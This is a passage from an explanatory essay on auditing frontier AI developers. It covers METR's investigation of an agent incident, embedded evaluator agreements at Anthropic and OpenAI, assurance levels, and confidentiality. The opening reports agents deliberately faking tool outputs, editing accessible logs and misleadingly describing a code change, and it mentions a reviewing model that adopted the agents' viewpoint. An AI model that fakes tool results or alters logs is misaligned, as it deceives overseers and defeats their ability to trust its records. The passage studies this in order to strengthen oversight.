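The transcripts had a similar weakness. In more than 7% of them, agents had deliberately faked the output of a tool. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that all the fakes the team saw were easy to notice. It adds that agents also edited some logs they could access, but the transcripts did not come from those logs. A developer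 should store transcripts where the model can't write to them, and a reviewer should compare a few tool outputs with the machine's own log.

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that same model. METR found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case it did not clearly label an agent's misleading description of a code change as malicious. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Using another company's model for part of the reading would have reduced this risk.

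OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase other passages. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that it worried while drafting the report about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. It stands by its findings, but it is not fully independent because it relies on companies to invite it to investigate future incidents.

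The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It is much weaker evidence about how OpenAI should change its training, because the investigators could not study the training or experiment on the main model.

After the attack, METR proposed that companies keep a systematic log of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations (The Decoder). A reviewer could also compare such a log with the incidents in a system card.

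### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. One reason is that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is a testing organisation, so it has an interest in more outside testing, but the incident supports its point because the main model involved was never meant for release.

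Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. Their access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

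| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, used by the biosecurity group SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

With third-tier access, an evaluator could probably trace a number to the runs behind it and read the excluded runs. To compare the run list with an independent record, they would also need compute or billing logs, which a risk assessment team may not normally use. The exception for privileged information could prevent them from seeing some drafts if lawyers had commented on them.

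OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. METR will be able to test saved versions of the model, read the records of training and test runs, and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

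Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Among other claims, it will assess the claim that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. A single transcript could disprove this, so Apollo will need a reliable list of all internal use even more than it would to check a percentage.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This rule does little harm where records exist, because an investigator should look for independent evidence of an insider's account anyway. It matters more for events that nobody wrote down. Hokuriku Electric's staff, for example, kept an unplanned chain reaction out of the plant's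 records for almost eight years. An evaluator who heard about such an event in an interview might not be able to publish it under a rule like this.

Money can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant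 business with the developers they assess.

At Creusot Forge, who set an audit's scope seemed to matter more than who paid for it. By that standard, METR's right to set its own priorities is promising, although OpenAI chose the training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

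### Graded levels of assurance

Auditors should state in their report how much they had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly describe one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions. At the top level, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

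| Level | What Brundage and colleagues say about it |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, and a starting point for all developers of leading models |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers, with more access and less reliance on their statements |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |

By this account, nobody can yet guarantee detecting a developer determined to deceive its auditors. Lower levels can still be useful, since a simple comparison of documents was enough to expose the forge's altered results.

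Several of the paper's listed authors work for organisations that do this kind of testing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit if developers adopted the proposal. But the levels make it easier to criticise an auditor, because if an auditor claims AAL-2, a reader can ask which of the company's statements the auditor checked against other records.

Nearly all of these arrangements are voluntary. The agreement that leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September commits them to working with outside auditors or evaluators, but they keep considerable control over what outsiders can see. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. Anthropic had backed the state's bill, SB 315, and in June 2026 Amodei went further, calling for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models (The Decoder).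 A legal duty to be audited would not be enough by itself, because if it were loosely worded, an auditor could satisfy it by examining only policies and procedures, without opening a run log.

### Security, confidentiality and cost

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A transcript of a successful cyberattack may contain working instructions for the attack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company also worries that evaluators who learn how its models are designed may later work for competitors.

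These are stronger arguments against publication than against inspection. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR's team at Anthropic works in a similar way. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

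Several of the checks also need very little secret information. To find that a card reported only 40 of 70 runs, a reviewer needs run numbers, dates and model versions, but not the model's design or the content of any attack. The published finding can be one sentence saying that the card left out 30 runs. A developer that cites secrecy to refuse even this check should have to explain why.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason for caution, particularly if the developer chooses the model and the auditor can't check any of the summaries against the originals.

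Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with openness when the confidential information is evidence of risk. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that companies may regard the information evaluators need to judge a model's risks as crucial intellectual property (NDTV). Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR responded by proposing private staff interviews, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic has since agreed that METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material, so readers can at least learn that the evaluator and the company disagree.

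The cost of checking varies widely. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits in its six days at OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also covered other analysis. At that rate, an AI-assisted reading of all 30 excluded runs in the invented example would cost about $9,000, and those transcripts would probably be much shorter. For a company that expects to invest $1 billion in evaluation, money is a poor reason to refuse a check of this size. Its researchers' time may be a better reason, since they are often busiest just before a release or after an incident. Reviewers would need less of that time if developers routinely kept complete run lists.

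### Where the comparison with nuclear records fails

A reviewer with the right model version can rerun an AI evaluation, but a test that breaks a component sample can't be repeated on the same piece. This is the clearest difference between the two fields, and it means that a false AI result doesn't leave the same permanent gap in the evidence.

This advantage lasts only while the developer keeps the model and lets reviewers use it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This was done for good security reasons, but METR could not reproduce any of the model's behaviour. Developers could instead keep such a model on an isolated system and let investigators use it there under supervision.

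Models also change far more quickly than steel parts. A reactor vessel stays in place for decades, so a two-year review is still useful when it ends. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose listing the conditions under which each finding holds and letting the finding expire when those conditions change. In the invented example, the reviewer's 15.7% applies to one version with one set of tools, and the developer may have replaced that version before the review is finished.

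Signed logs carry a cryptographic code that reveals changes made to a record after signing, but the code can't show that the record was true when it was signed.

The lack of a settled code is a more serious problem. French regulations require 60 joules, and Areva could not change that figure when a dome failed to reach it. In the example, the developer set the 10% limit itself and can revise it. It also designed the practice network, and a harder or easier one would have given a different rate. A reviewer can confirm that the model succeeded in 11 of 70 runs, but no outside standard defines a safe rate.
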